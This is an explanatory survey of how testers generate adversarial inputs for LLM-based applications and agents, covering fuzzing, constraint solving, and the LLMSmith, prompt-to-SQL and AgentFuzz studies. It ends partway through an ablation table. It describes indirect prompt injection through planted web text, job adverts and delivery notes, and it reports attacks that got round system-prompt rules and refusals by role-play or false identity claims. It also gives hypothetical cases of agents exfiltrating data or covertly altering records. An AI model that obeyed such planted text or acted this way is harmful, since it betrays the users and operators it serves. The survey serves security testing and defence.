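# Automated generation of adversarial inputs for software built on language models

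## How software built on a language model works, and how testers search it for failures

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. An LLM application is a program that sends text to such a model and uses the reply in its own code. Examples include a translation button in a word processor and a system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. *LIDL* (2026), a paper on locating defects in this kind of software, distinguishes three designs. In the first, the program simply calls the model, as a code-completion plug-in does. In the second, called retrieval-augmented generation, the program first fetches relevant documents and sends them to the model along with the question. In the third, called an agent, the model chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, over one or more steps. A tool is any function that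 the application lets the model call, such as a web search, a database query or a code runner.

Testers want to find the inputs that make these programs misbehave before attackers or customers do. Their main methods, fuzzing and constraint solving, are older than language models. In fuzzing, testers run a program on many generated inputs and watch for failures. In constraint solving, they use the program's logic to work out an input that will make it follow a chosen path.

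Two subjects in this literature share a vocabulary and are easy to confuse. In one, researchers use a language model to write test inputs for ordinary code, such as a Python library. In the other, the program under test contains a language model. Generating adversarial inputs for LLM applications belongs to the second. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), a study of bugs in agents, treats the two as separate bodies of work. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) includes both in a list of work that adapts testing ideas to agents. The list puts ToolFuzz and ChainFuzzer, which test the tools that agents call, next to a project whose agent hunts for bugs in ordinary Python packages. Success at one task is weak evidence about the other. Showing that a model writes good tests for a sorting function doesn't show how to test the model's own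 replies.

### One request through an agent

In this invented example, which uses standard parts, an agent answers a shop manager's questions about orders. The developer has given it two tools, one that runs a database query and one that fetches a web page. The manager asks how many of the March orders went out late, and the following happens.

1. The program joins the question to a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and to a short description of each tool.
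2. It sends the whole text to the model. The model returns more text, in this case a small structured record that names the query tool and contains a query in SQL, the usual language of databases.
3. A parser turns the record into something the program can execute, namely a function name and a set of arguments.
4. The program runs the tool and gets back some rows.
5. It adds the rows to the text so far and calls the model again. The model may ask for another tool, or it may write the answer that the manager sees.

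The tool descriptions in step 1 matter because the shop agent has no code that connects questions about orders to the database. That connection depends on how the model uses a few English sentences. Before proposing a more secure design, *ACE* (2025) describes a typical system in which the model matches the user's goal to the available tools using their descriptions, then builds its plan from the match.

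Many agents run this loop in a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act", which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations in one run. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and that a misunderstanding in the first step can go undetected until the agent is stuck in an infinite loop.

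### Where untrusted text gets in

The most obvious way to get adversarial text into the model's input is through the user's question, since anyone can type anything if the public can reach the agent. Such text can also enter through the tools. Suppose the order table has a column for delivery notes, which customers fill in themselves. When a query returns those rows, text written by strangers enters the model's input alongside the developer's instructions, even though the shop owns the database. A fetched web page can bring in text in the same way.

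Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never talks to the model but plants text where the application is likely to retrieve it. The attacker can put the text on a web page or in a code repository, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick the user into copying and pasting it. When the researchers tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, instructions on a web page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them.

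Bing Chat's behavior in early 2023 is a poor guide to how often today's models follow instructions planted in retrieved text. Greshake and colleagues' comparison of processing such text to running untrusted code has held up better. They made it because data and instructions reach the model in the same form. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) draws the boundary an application would need by treating the system designer's prompt as trusted and retrieved documents, tool results and website HTML as untrusted. The user's own message fits this division awkwardly, because the agent should treat a manager's question as an instruction to follow, but should follow a stranger's message on a public site only within limits.

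### Where the request can go wrong

Most developers take the agent loop from a framework, a library such as LangChain or AutoGen, instead of writing it themselves. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in five of these libraries. It first sorts failures into levels. A framework-level bug is a defect in the library's source code. An application-level bug comes from a developer who misused the library or wrote faulty logic on top of it. In a task-level failure, all the code works as intended but the agent still fails at its objective, for instance because the model made something up.

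All of these can affect the shop agent. The model may search the web when the answer is in the database, or write a query that counts data from the wrong year. Its reply may not match the format that the parser's code requires, which Islam and colleagues class as a parsing bug. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in LangChain, which receives a tool call from the model in pieces and joins them. The model Qwen3 left the tool's name and identifier out of the later pieces, and the joining failed. The code around a tool can also have ordinary bugs. In one AutoGen bug, a search client closed too early, so later calls to it failed.

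In one of their cases, from the framework SmolAgents, a manager agent could not assign work to its team members because the framework's built-in system prompt gave an argument's name as "request" instead of "task". A compiler would not catch this error because it was in the English text of the prompt.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing began in 1988 as a class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller's team fed random input to Unix utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 per cent of those they tried. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the inputs it expects. The definition suits an image decoder better than a chatbot, because an image file can be malformed, whereas a chat box accepts any text. Unexpected inputs to an LLM application are therefore mostly unexpected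 in their meaning, although the code around the model still has formats that an input can violate.

A fuzzer usually starts from seeds, which are inputs that it alters to make new ones. *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) describes the basic loop, in which the fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it, runs the program on the result and reads the feedback. If the run failed or did something interesting, the fuzzer stores the input, which can then serve as a seed. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, mutates seeds by flipping random bits and bytes, doing arithmetic on the data or inserting special values. It also gives each seed an "energy", which *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) explains as the amount of time to spend on variants of that seed. Bit flips work well on binary files but mostly produce typing errors in sentences, so a fuzzer for LLM applications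 needs mutations that change words and meanings.

Fuzzers differ in how much they observe of each run. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer also gets partial information from inside the program, usually coverage, which is a record of which parts of the code ran. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, which takes much more computation per input. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are unclear and that they classified some tools by judgement.

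A four-line program shows what the extra information can and cannot buy.

```
y = read_integer()
z = 2 * y
if z == 12:
    fail()
```

If a black-box fuzzer tries random 32-bit integers, only two of the 4.3 billion possible values trigger the failure: 6, and a large negative number that overflows to 12 when doubled. At 500 runs a second, the fuzzer would need about fifty days on average to find one of them. If each run also had to wait one second for a language model, it would need 68 years. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) makes the general point that random mutation is extremely unlikely to satisfy such a narrow condition.

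Coverage does not help here, because the inputs 5 and 5,000 execute the same lines, so neither counts as progress. It helps when a program checks a condition in stages. For example, if a program checks a four-byte file header one byte at a time, a greybox fuzzer can keep any input that gets one byte further and build on it. If the fuzzer works on the right byte each time, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, compared with up to 4.3 billion for guessing all four bytes together.

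Coverage-guided fuzzers try to reach any code that earlier inputs have not run. Directed greybox fuzzing tries to reach a location the tester chooses, such as a line that executes whatever code it receives. The fuzzer uses partial information about the program to favour seeds whose runs came closer to that location.

### Solving for the input

A person reading the four-line program would solve 2y = 12 rather than guess at random. Symbolic execution automates that step. It runs the program with a symbol in place of the input, so y stays y and z becomes the expression 2y. At the branch, the analysis splits in two and gives each side a path condition, which is the set of constraints an input must satisfy for the program to go that way. Here the path conditions are 2y ≠ 12 and 2y = 12. A constraint solver such as Z3 then looks for values that satisfy a given condition, and for 2y = 12 it returns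 y = 6.

Each check along a program's path adds a constraint on the input. If the program first checked that y was positive, the input would have to satisfy both y > 0 and 2y = 12 to reach the failure.

Concolic execution (the word joins "concrete" and "symbolic") finds the same answer by running the program. The tool starts with any input, say y = 5. The program computes z = 10 and finishes normally, while the tool records the condition that held during the run, 2y ≠ 12. The tool then negates that condition and passes 2y = 12 to the solver, which returns y = 6. The second run uses that value and fails, so the tool finds the failure in two runs, whereas the black-box fuzzer needed about two billion. Security researchers also call the technique white-box fuzzing, a term that Manès and colleagues trace to Patrice Godefroid in 2007.

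The method has well-known limits even on ordinary code. Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, so thirty branches produce over a billion. The solver cannot handle some conditions, such as a requirement that the input's cryptographic hash equal a given value. The method also relies on a program taking the same path whenever it receives the same input, which LLM applications often don't do. A model call between y and z would be even harder to handle, because the solver would no longer have a simple equation to solve.

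### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

Security testers often care more about where an attacker's data can travel than about whether a program crashes. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program. A sink is a function call that is dangerous if an attacker controls its arguments, such as one that executes code. Between them, a sanitizer should check or transform the data to make it safe for that sink. Taint analysis marks data at the source and tracks it through the program. If marked data reaches a sink without adequate sanitization, the program has a taint-style vulnerability.

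The word "sanitizer" has a second meaning, and the same papers may use both. In fuzzing C programs, a sanitizer is a tool that adds checks to a program so that the program stops as soon as a hidden memory error occurs.

In the shop agent, the sources are the user's question, the customers' delivery notes and any web page that the agent fetches. The database call is a sink. A sanitizer might reject every query that does more than read from the order table. The model makes it hard to trace data from source to sink. In ordinary code, data moves by assignment and copying, and an analysis can follow it from variable to variable. The model's reply is new text, and the program's code does not show how much of the reply, if any, derives from a delivery note. An analyst can be cautious and mark every reply as tainted whenever any untrusted text went in. But then nearly every tool call in the application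 looks like a vulnerability, and somebody has to find out which ones an attacker could exploit.

### The oracle problem

The methods described so far produce inputs and runs, but testers also need a way to decide whether the behaviour in a given run was a failure, which they call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as distinguishing the correct behaviour for an input from potentially incorrect behaviour. Without an automated oracle, a person has to judge each result, and a fuzzer produces results far faster than people can read them.

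Miller's team had an oracle that took almost no effort to apply. A utility failed if it crashed or hung, and otherwise it passed. This works very well for C code, because many serious memory errors crash the program, and the inserted checks catch more of them.

The crash oracle is still somewhat useful for LLM applications, since their parsers, tools and frameworks are ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues found that crashes and errors made up 54 per cent of the framework bugs they examined, and unexpected outputs 10 per cent. They recommend fuzzing to find the crashes and errors. Islam and colleagues studied bugs in agents built on such frameworks. Crashes accounted for 61 per cent of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 47 per cent of those from GitHub. Incorrect output accounted for about 15 to 17 per cent, and silent failure for 2 and 6 per cent respectively. These figures probably overstate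 the share of bugs that a crash oracle would catch, because both teams counted bugs that somebody had noticed and either written up or fixed, and a crash is hard to miss. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately excluded task-level failures.

Software built on a language model can give a fluent wrong answer without crashing. If the shop agent's query counts the late orders for March of the wrong year, the SQL still runs and the manager gets a well-written sentence with the wrong number in it. To catch the error, a tester needs the right number from another source. Often there is no single right answer. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent may give different and equally acceptable replies to the same question, and that what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. A test must allow for that variation and still catch real errors. The same test may also pass on one run and fail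 on the next with no change to the software.

Security failures can also occur without causing an error. If the shop agent also has a tool for sending email, a delivery note could induce it to send the customer list to an outside address. Every step would succeed, from the well-formed tool call to the sending of the email. The run would be a failure because nobody with authority over the agent asked for the list to be sent. To detect this automatically, a tester needs a statement of what the agent may do and on whose instructions. A formal specification, which a machine can check without interpretation, would provide this, but most applications have only a system prompt in ordinary English. Testers therefore use partial substitutes, such as rules about particular tool calls or a second model acting as judge.

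## What surveys of published applications have found

Researchers can learn about failures without generating any inputs. They can search published code for a path from the user's text to a function known to be dangerous. They can also study bug reports, in which someone else has already judged the behaviour to be wrong, which solves much of the oracle problem.

### Tracing calls back from dangerous functions

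Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) used a tool called LLMSmith to carry out an early survey of this kind, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. In remote code execution (RCE), an attacker runs code of their choosing on someone else's server. The researchers suspected that LLM applications were open to it because many frameworks answered questions about data by asking the model for a Python program and running whatever it returned.

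LLMSmith reads a framework's source code without running it. It works backwards from the danger:

1. It takes a sink, such as Python's `exec`, which runs any code it receives, and searches the framework's files for that name.
2. For the matching files only, it builds a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which.
3. It finds the functions that call the sink, takes each of these as the new target, and repeats the search.
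4. It stops when it reaches a function that application developers call directly, or when it finds no more callers.

In one LangChain call chain, the developer calls a function that creates an agent to answer questions about a table of data. The agent loads a Python tool, which passes its argument to `exec`.

LLMSmith is fast partly because it searches backwards and partly because it leaves out data-flow analysis. It found 51 chains across the eleven frameworks in the study in under a minute. PyCG, an existing call-graph tool, found 13 and produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex in 24 hours. Without data-flow analysis, a chain shows that one function can lead to another but not that an attacker controls what arrives at the sink, so Liu and colleagues checked that by hand.

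The team concluded that 44 of the 51 chains could run arbitrary code. Some of the other seven came from confusion between functions with the same name, and in others an attacker could not control the sink's arguments. Auto-GPT was the only framework in which the team found no vulnerability. It ran its code inside a Docker container, which isolates a program from the machine it runs on, although other researchers had earlier found a way out of that container.

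The team found 20 vulnerabilities in the remaining ten frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the vulnerabilities. Thirteen received CVE identifiers, the numbers used in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities through a prompt, while the others needed a malicious file or a direct request to the server. For 11 of the 17, the attacker also needed wording that overcame the system prompt or the model's refusals. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables, wrapped each user's question in a long template. The researchers believe that this drew the model's attention away from their much shorter malicious request. The template accidentally blocked the attack until they found wording that got past it.

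The main weakness of call chains as evidence is that a chain can exist in the code even if no prompt can drive the program to its end. Whether a prompt can do so depends on the model and the text around the user's question, and neither appears in the call graph. The search can also miss real chains. Eight of the 51 involved calls that are not explicit in the source code, and LLMSmith handled six of them.

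### From frameworks to working applications

Liu and colleagues then looked for applications that had inherited these flaws. They searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions, got 453 repositories, and ended up with 24 working websites whose source code was public. They found another 27 applications in app markets and on social networks by searching for similar descriptions. (It is a coincidence that the total is again 51.)

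LLMSmith sent each application a series of prepared prompts, moving to the next stage when the previous one succeeded. An early stage tested whether the application could run code. Because a model that cannot run code may still invent a plausible result, LLMSmith asked for the hash of a random string, the decoding of an obscure text format and the result of a long arithmetic calculation, and required two correct answers out of three. A stronger model might manage the last two without running code, so the test would probably need harder questions today.

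Twenty applications passed that stage. The attacks eventually succeeded on 17, giving remote code execution on 16 and SQL injection on one. The team could take lasting control of the server on 14 applications.

| Outcome | Source code public | Source code not public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 14 | 3 |
| Application malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 |
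| Application ran code with protection | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown reason | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to the advantage of reading an application's code before attacking it. That may explain part of the gap, but how the applications were selected matters at least as much. The team chose the applications in the first column because they call a function already known to be vulnerable, while those in the second only had similar descriptions, and a third of them could not run code at all. Because the team looked for applications likely to be vulnerable, 17 out of 51 is also a poor estimate of the share of LLM applications that were vulnerable.

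The counts date from the first years of these frameworks, and the prompts that worked on models like GPT-3.5 may fail on current ones. Running code written by a model on the server without an adequate check is still a mistake with newer models. The two protected applications ran the code in the user's browser, where an attacker can do little harm to the server. Liu and colleagues thought few developers would do the same because the browser version of Python loads slowly and supports fewer libraries.

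### Prompt-to-SQL injection

The same structure appears when the model's output goes to a database. In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into a form, and an unsafe program inserts it into its own query. Defences look for places where user data has become a command. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues argue in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* that these defences cannot help when a model writes the whole query, because there is no fixed template for the data to break out of. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), which treats this attack as one case of a wider pattern in web applications, points out that the attacker doesn't need to know SQL either, since an instruction in plain language is enough.

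Pedro and colleagues built a small job-listing site with a LangChain chatbot that had full permissions on the site's database. They ran seven attacks against it, 20 times each, using GPT-3.5. With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot wrote whatever query the user asked for, including one that deleted a table. The researchers then added instructions forbidding any change to the database. Their first attempt to get around these instructions failed, but asking the model to play a different role worked. An instruction to show users only their own records also failed when the attacker claimed to be somebody else.

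Two further attacks were indirect. In one, text planted in a job advert made the chatbot tell other people that there were no jobs. In the other, planted text made an agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, then run a harmless query to hide the change. The shop agent's delivery notes are open to the same attacks, though customers could use them to change records only if the agent's database account had write access.

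Every attack worked every time on the designs it applied to, except that the false answer about jobs appeared in only 60 per cent of runs when the chatbot was an agent. The researchers selected these seven examples from many attempts, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

The team then tested five open-source applications installed on their own machines. Two hired security analysts each had up to three hours to attack each application. The researchers also trained a small language model to write attacks, starting from 361 prompts, 75 of which had worked, and let it try up to 40 prompts per attack. There were 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack.

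| Model inside the application | Cases | Analysts succeeded | Automated generator succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 22 | 11 |

The generator did almost as well as the analysts on GPT-3.5 but found almost nothing on GPT-4, where the analysts showed that all 12 attacks were possible. A developer who had relied on the generator would have concluded that moving to GPT-4 fixed most of the problem. Pedro and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the task and the small training set. Both the models under attack and the models available for writing attacks have improved greatly since, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Caution is still warranted, because a weak generator can find nothing even when attacks are possible.

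One of the five applications, Dataherald, used ordinary code to reject queries that write to the database, so attacks that depended on writing were impossible there, whatever the model produced. Instructions in the prompt gave no such guarantee. The sample is limited because the researchers favoured popular projects and two of the five applications come from the same repository.

### Ordinary bugs in the frameworks

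Security flaws are a small part of what goes wrong in this software. Xue, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, examined bugs in libraries of the LangChain type. According to Long, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *LogicHunter*, a paper that shares two authors with it, the causes fit categories that any software engineer would recognise:

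- misuse of a programming interface
- incompatible versions or components
- wrong assignments
- wrong parameters or arguments
- faulty code logic
- import errors
- typing mistakes
- poor handling of exceptions
- errors in numerical computation

Long and colleagues argue that planning and the choice of tools mostly happen in the applications built on a framework, while the framework itself is conventional code. If they are right, testers can use much of what they already know, and Long's team did find new framework bugs with a fuzzer. The effects of these bugs can still be specific to agents. Xue and colleagues report that framework bugs spread to the applications that depend on them, where they cause tasks to go wrong, calls to outside services to fail and the agent to lose track of its context.

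I would expect some of this ordinariness to come from the method, however.

*Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (2026) says that Xue's team matched pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) to the parts of the library they affect. A study that starts from code changes will mostly find causes in code. Zhang and colleagues similarly kept only reports that had led to a fix in the framework's core.

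Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied issue reports in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. The harness is the code around the model that parses its replies, controls the agent's loop and manages its context. They describe bugs that occur only when a particular reply from the model triggers an abnormal reaction in the agent, so inspecting the model or the code alone cannot explain them. The LangChain failure with Qwen3 seems to be one of these bugs, because an ordinary defect in the framework did no harm until that model's replies exposed it.

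The two findings are compatible, since a bug can have a conventional cause and an unusual trigger. The trigger matters more to a tester, because varying the user's question may never produce the model reply that exposes the bug. In that case, the tester has to vary the model's replies directly.

### What developers test

Huo and colleagues cite *Tangent*, a 2026 study by Pan, Stennett and colleagues of open-source agent projects, in which only about 7 to 8 per cent of the tests developers wrote target non-functional requirements. These requirements concern how a system behaves beyond giving the right output, such as its security, speed, privacy and recovery from faults. Most of these tests concern security, so security tests make up between 4 and 8 per cent of the total.

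Huo and colleagues suggest that the share is low because the tests are hard to write. Testing for prompt injection requires adversarial inputs, and developers have no systematic way to construct them. Testing how an agent handles a tool timeout requires a way to cause one on purpose, which current frameworks rarely provide.

The share of tests that target security is a rough measure of effort, because a test that runs thousands of generated inputs counts the same as one that checks a single value. Developers also do some checking outside the test suite. Huo and colleagues describe teams that inspect trajectories in separate monitoring tools while debugging and rarely turn those checks into automated tests. A company may also hire people to attack its agent without recording it in the repository. The figure is good evidence that routine, repeatable security tests are scarce in open-source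 agent projects, but weaker evidence of how carefully anyone has examined a particular agent.

### Which flaws enter the public record

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembles 116 reported vulnerabilities into a dataset called LiLCVE and uses it to measure how well language models can repair such flaws. Testers can practise on these real defects, but the dataset does not show how common they are, because it includes only flaws that somebody found and reported.

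People find more flaws in software when they can read its code and when many others use it. Liu's team chose well-known frameworks, and Pedro's team used GitHub stars to pick applications. Islam and colleagues gathered 2,929 posts by searching for terms such as LangChain, AutoGen and OpenAI, then kept the 951 that were relevant. An agent that a bank built for its own staff is unlikely to appear in any of these samples, however many bugs it has.

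Liu's and Pedro's teams carried out their attacks themselves, Pedro's team only on local copies. Their results, the developers' confirmations and the CVE numbers show that an attacker could have exploited the flaws, but not that anyone else did. Showing that would take other evidence, such as server logs or a victim's incident report.

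## Fuzzing aimed at dangerous function calls

A call chain in the source code shows that an agent could reach a dangerous function, but someone still has to find a prompt that takes it there. AgentFuzz automates that search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, present it as the first fuzzer for taint-style vulnerabilities in agents. (The team is mostly at Fudan University and is separate from the one that built LLMSmith, whose first author is also called Liu.)

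AgentFuzz is a directed greybox fuzzer. It takes one sink at a time, writes a request in English that might lead the agent to it, and records which functions run. It then rewrites the request until harmless test text reaches the sink or time runs out. It imitates an attacker who can type to the agent, usually through a web interface. It does not plant text in web pages or delivery notes.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) points out that mature taint-analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep lose track of any data flow that passes through a model, because they never mark the model's reply as a source. A fuzzer doesn't have to trace that flow, since it can insert text into the program's input and check whether the text reaches a dangerous function call.

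### A flaw behind an indirect call

The team illustrates the method with a flaw, since patched, in a popular open-source agent. The agent's tools were a document search built on the search engine Elasticsearch, a web search, and a second document search that also checked permissions. If the text sent to the third tool included the term `source_doc`, the tool split the text at the colon and passed the second part to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates any expression it receives.

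To exploit this, an attacker must get the model to choose the permission-checking tool, get text of the right form into its argument, and put something harmful after the colon. *PBFuzz* (2025), which deals with conventional software, separates the constraints on reaching vulnerable code from those on triggering the flaw. In the agent, the choice of tool is a reachability constraint, and meeting it depends on how the model interprets a sentence.

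A static search also fails here. The program looks up whichever tool the model's reply names and calls that tool's `run` method. This call is indirect, meaning that the line of code making it does not name the function that will run. A search backwards from `eval` therefore stops at the tool, before it reaches the user's request. LLMSmith needs a chain of calls that reaches back to a function users can call, so it tends to miss flaws like this one.

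### From function names to a request

AgentFuzz starts from a list of sinks that the researchers wrote by hand, covering functions that run Python code or system commands, query a database, fetch a web address or fill in a page template. It uses CodeQL to find every call site, where the application calls one of these functions, and traces the callers backwards until it finds no more. For the flawed search tool, the resulting call chain contains only two functions, `eval` and `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck.similarity_search`.

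AgentFuzz uses the names in those two links as a description of what the code does. Developers usually name a class or method after its purpose, so the names in a chain indicate what a user would have to ask for to trigger the calls. An analysis that needs the complete route could do little with those two links.

AgentFuzz gives a language model the chain and one worked example, in which a chain from a calculator to `eval` produces a request to calculate 3 × (4 + 5). The model infers what the component does, writes a request that should need that component, and checks that the request and component match. Each chain gets its own seed, which is an ordinary request that is not yet malicious.

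The method depends on informative names. A class called `Handler2` would give the model very little information, although a tester could perhaps supply the tool's English description instead.

### Choosing which seed to work on

AgentFuzz runs each seed, records the functions the agent executed, and computes a score F. It then works on the seed with the highest score.

```
F = αS + βD − P
D = x^(−k)
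P = γ · (selections of this seed) + η · (selections of its call chain)
```

S is a semantic score from 0 to 10, which a language model assigns by comparing the names of the functions that ran with the names in the target chain. A 10 means the prompt triggered the target, an 8 or 9 means the agent ran functions close in meaning to the target, and a 0 means it ran unrelated functions.

D is larger when the code that ran is closer to the sink. x is the length of the shortest control-flow path from any executed function to the sink. If the analysis finds no such path, x is infinite and D is zero. P is a penalty that stops the fuzzer from working on the same seed indefinitely.

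The published weights are α = 0.5, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and k = 1. Suppose a seed has a semantic score of 8 and comes within two steps of the sink. AgentFuzz has already selected the seed three times and its chain five times. Then:

```
F = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1/2 − (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5)
  = 4 + 0.25 − 1.1
  = 3.15
```

Now suppose another seed has the same selection counts and a semantic score of 9, but its run has no known path to the sink. Its score is 4.5 + 0 − 1.1 = 3.4, so AgentFuzz works on it first. The semantic score has more influence than distance even though α and β are equal, because S goes up to 10 and D only up to 1. S can add up to 5 points to the total, while D can add at most 0.5, the same as a single point of S.

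The penalty lowers a seed's score by 0.3 each time it is selected, because the selection counts against both the seed and its chain. Other seeds from the same chain lose 0.1. If two seeds from one chain differ by a single semantic point, the better one loses its lead after three selections.

It makes sense to favour meaning over distance because indirect calls leave gaps in the control-flow graph, so many seeds have an infinite distance and D cannot separate them. Even with a complete graph, the web search and the plain document search might be equally far from `eval`, although a request that triggers the document search needs much less rewriting. *VeriGrey* (2026) makes the related argument that covering more of an agent's branches does not necessarily reveal more of its behaviours.

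The semantic score also has a weakness, because it is only a model's rating of a list of names. The team set the model's temperature to 0, which makes the ratings more consistent but not more accurate. The team also chose the weights by running AgentFuzz on some of the applications later used in the evaluation, which may have inflated the results slightly.

### Rewriting the request and checking the sink

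AgentFuzz's functionality mutator rewords a seed when the agent picks the wrong tool. It gives a language model the seed, the functions that ran and the target chain, and the model identifies and changes the wording that led to the wrong choice. Suppose a seed asks the agent to find some documents with Elasticsearch, and the agent picks the plain document search. Asking for a search with a permission check is enough to make the agent pick the intended tool.

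AgentFuzz keeps a separate chat session for each seed. The session contains the earlier rewrites, with the reasoning behind each one, the functions it triggered and its score, so the model can build on what worked and avoid repeating mistakes.

Even if the agent chooses the right tool, a condition in the code, such as the test for `source_doc`, can stop the run from reaching the sink. AgentFuzz has an argument mutator based on a constraint solver for these cases. It uses a language model to select which mutator to apply, giving it the seed's scores, the condition nearest the sink among those the run reached, and the values of the variables in that condition. If the run has nothing in common with the known path to the sink, AgentFuzz favours changing the meaning of the request.

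Once the agent reaches the sink, AgentFuzz stops mutating and puts a harmless marker into the request. The marker is an instruction to print the number 1 if the sink runs Python code, or the address a computer uses for itself if the sink fetches web addresses. AgentFuzz has monitoring code attached to every sink on its list and reports a vulnerability only if the marker arrives. It checks the syntax tree of what arrives, which should distinguish a marker that would run as code from the same characters inside a quoted string.

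This test oracle works without a specification of what the application is for. It applies one general rule, that a user's text should not reach these functions without an adequate check. The rule fits the document search, whose users had no reason to run Python. It fits less well when an agent's purpose is to run code for its users. The marker may then be meant to reach the function, and whether the agent is vulnerable depends on how well the developer has isolated the code. The rule also misses any failure that involves no listed function. If the shop agent used a permitted email tool to send the customer list to a stranger, AgentFuzz would not report it.

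Fuzzers can also test for something other than a marker's arrival. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a directed greybox fuzzer that looks for prompts that make an agent exhaust its resources. It uses a language model to write seeds suited to the agent's functions, and it found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 widely used agents. Testers using this approach must decide how much resource consumption is too much, which is harder than checking whether a marker arrived.

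### Thirty-four flaws in twenty applications

For the main evaluation, Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose 20 open-source applications that had a web service and more than 1,000 stars on GitHub; 13 of them had more than 10,000. Both AgentFuzz and the agents used GPT-4o with the temperature set to 0. The researchers added the monitoring code to each application by hand and specified where AgentFuzz should send its prompts, so the process is not fully automatic.

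AgentFuzz identified 828 sink call sites and spent up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the applications, and the researchers confirmed all of them. They then showed that an attacker could exploit each one by replacing the marker with a harmful payload, though 14 of the exploits also needed prompt injection to get past the developer's instructions or the model's refusals.

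| Type of flaw | What the attacker controls | Found | Needed prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Python code that the server runs | 13 | 9 |
| Server-side request forgery | An address that the server contacts | 10 | 0 |
| Command injection | A system command | 5 | 3 |
| SQL injection | A database query | 4 | 0 |
| Server-side template injection | A page template that can contain code | 2 | 2 |
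| Total | | 34 | 14 |

Some of these flaws were in parts of the software that a developer would not think of as code-running tools. In one agent, a function that handled task output passed everything between the first and last square brackets in the model's reply to `eval`. Another agent rendered the model's reply as a template, using a library whose templates can contain expressions.

AgentFuzz used an average of 0.69 million tokens per application, which cost at most $6.90 at January 2025 prices.

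The paper's abstract and its table of flaws give 23 CVE identifiers, with the other 11 flaws still awaiting one, but one passage in the text gives 27. The laboratory's page for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* still gave 23 in December 2025, so 23 is the safer figure.

### The comparison with LLMSmith

The team ran LLMSmith on the same 20 applications. Of its 342 reports, 10 were real vulnerabilities, all of which AgentFuzz had also found. LLMSmith's precision, the share of its reports that were real, was 2.9 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for AgentFuzz.

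Most of that gap comes from what each tool counts as a report. LLMSmith's static search reports any route that might be dangerous, while AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after the marker reaches the sink. When the researchers disabled other parts of AgentFuzz, it found fewer flaws but still made no false reports, which suggests that the sink check accounts for the precision. The difference still matters to developers, who would get 342 suspected flaws from LLMSmith and 34 working demonstrations from AgentFuzz.

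LLMSmith missed 25 known flaws. Nine involved indirect calls, which are hard to trace with static analysis in Python. The other 16 involved functions absent from its sink list, which contained only `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`. Those 16 are weak evidence for fuzzing, because a developer could add the missing functions to the list. LLMSmith found 10 of the 19 flaws that used sinks on its list.

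The flaws a tool finds depend heavily on its list of dangerous functions. The LLMSmith survey found no flaws in AutoGPT, but AgentFuzz found three, two involving templates and one involving web requests. LLMSmith doesn't search for either kind.

*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a newer static analyser that detected 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities in a benchmark, with six false reports. Over half of those vulnerabilities concerned exposed credentials or the configuration of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, and AgentFuzz does not look for either kind. Agent Audit does not run prompts, so it cannot show that an attack works. Its precision on the benchmark is also a poor guide to its precision on whole applications, where most calls to dangerous functions are harmless.

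### Which parts of AgentFuzz did the work

The researchers disabled one part of AgentFuzz at a time and ran it again on the same applications.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
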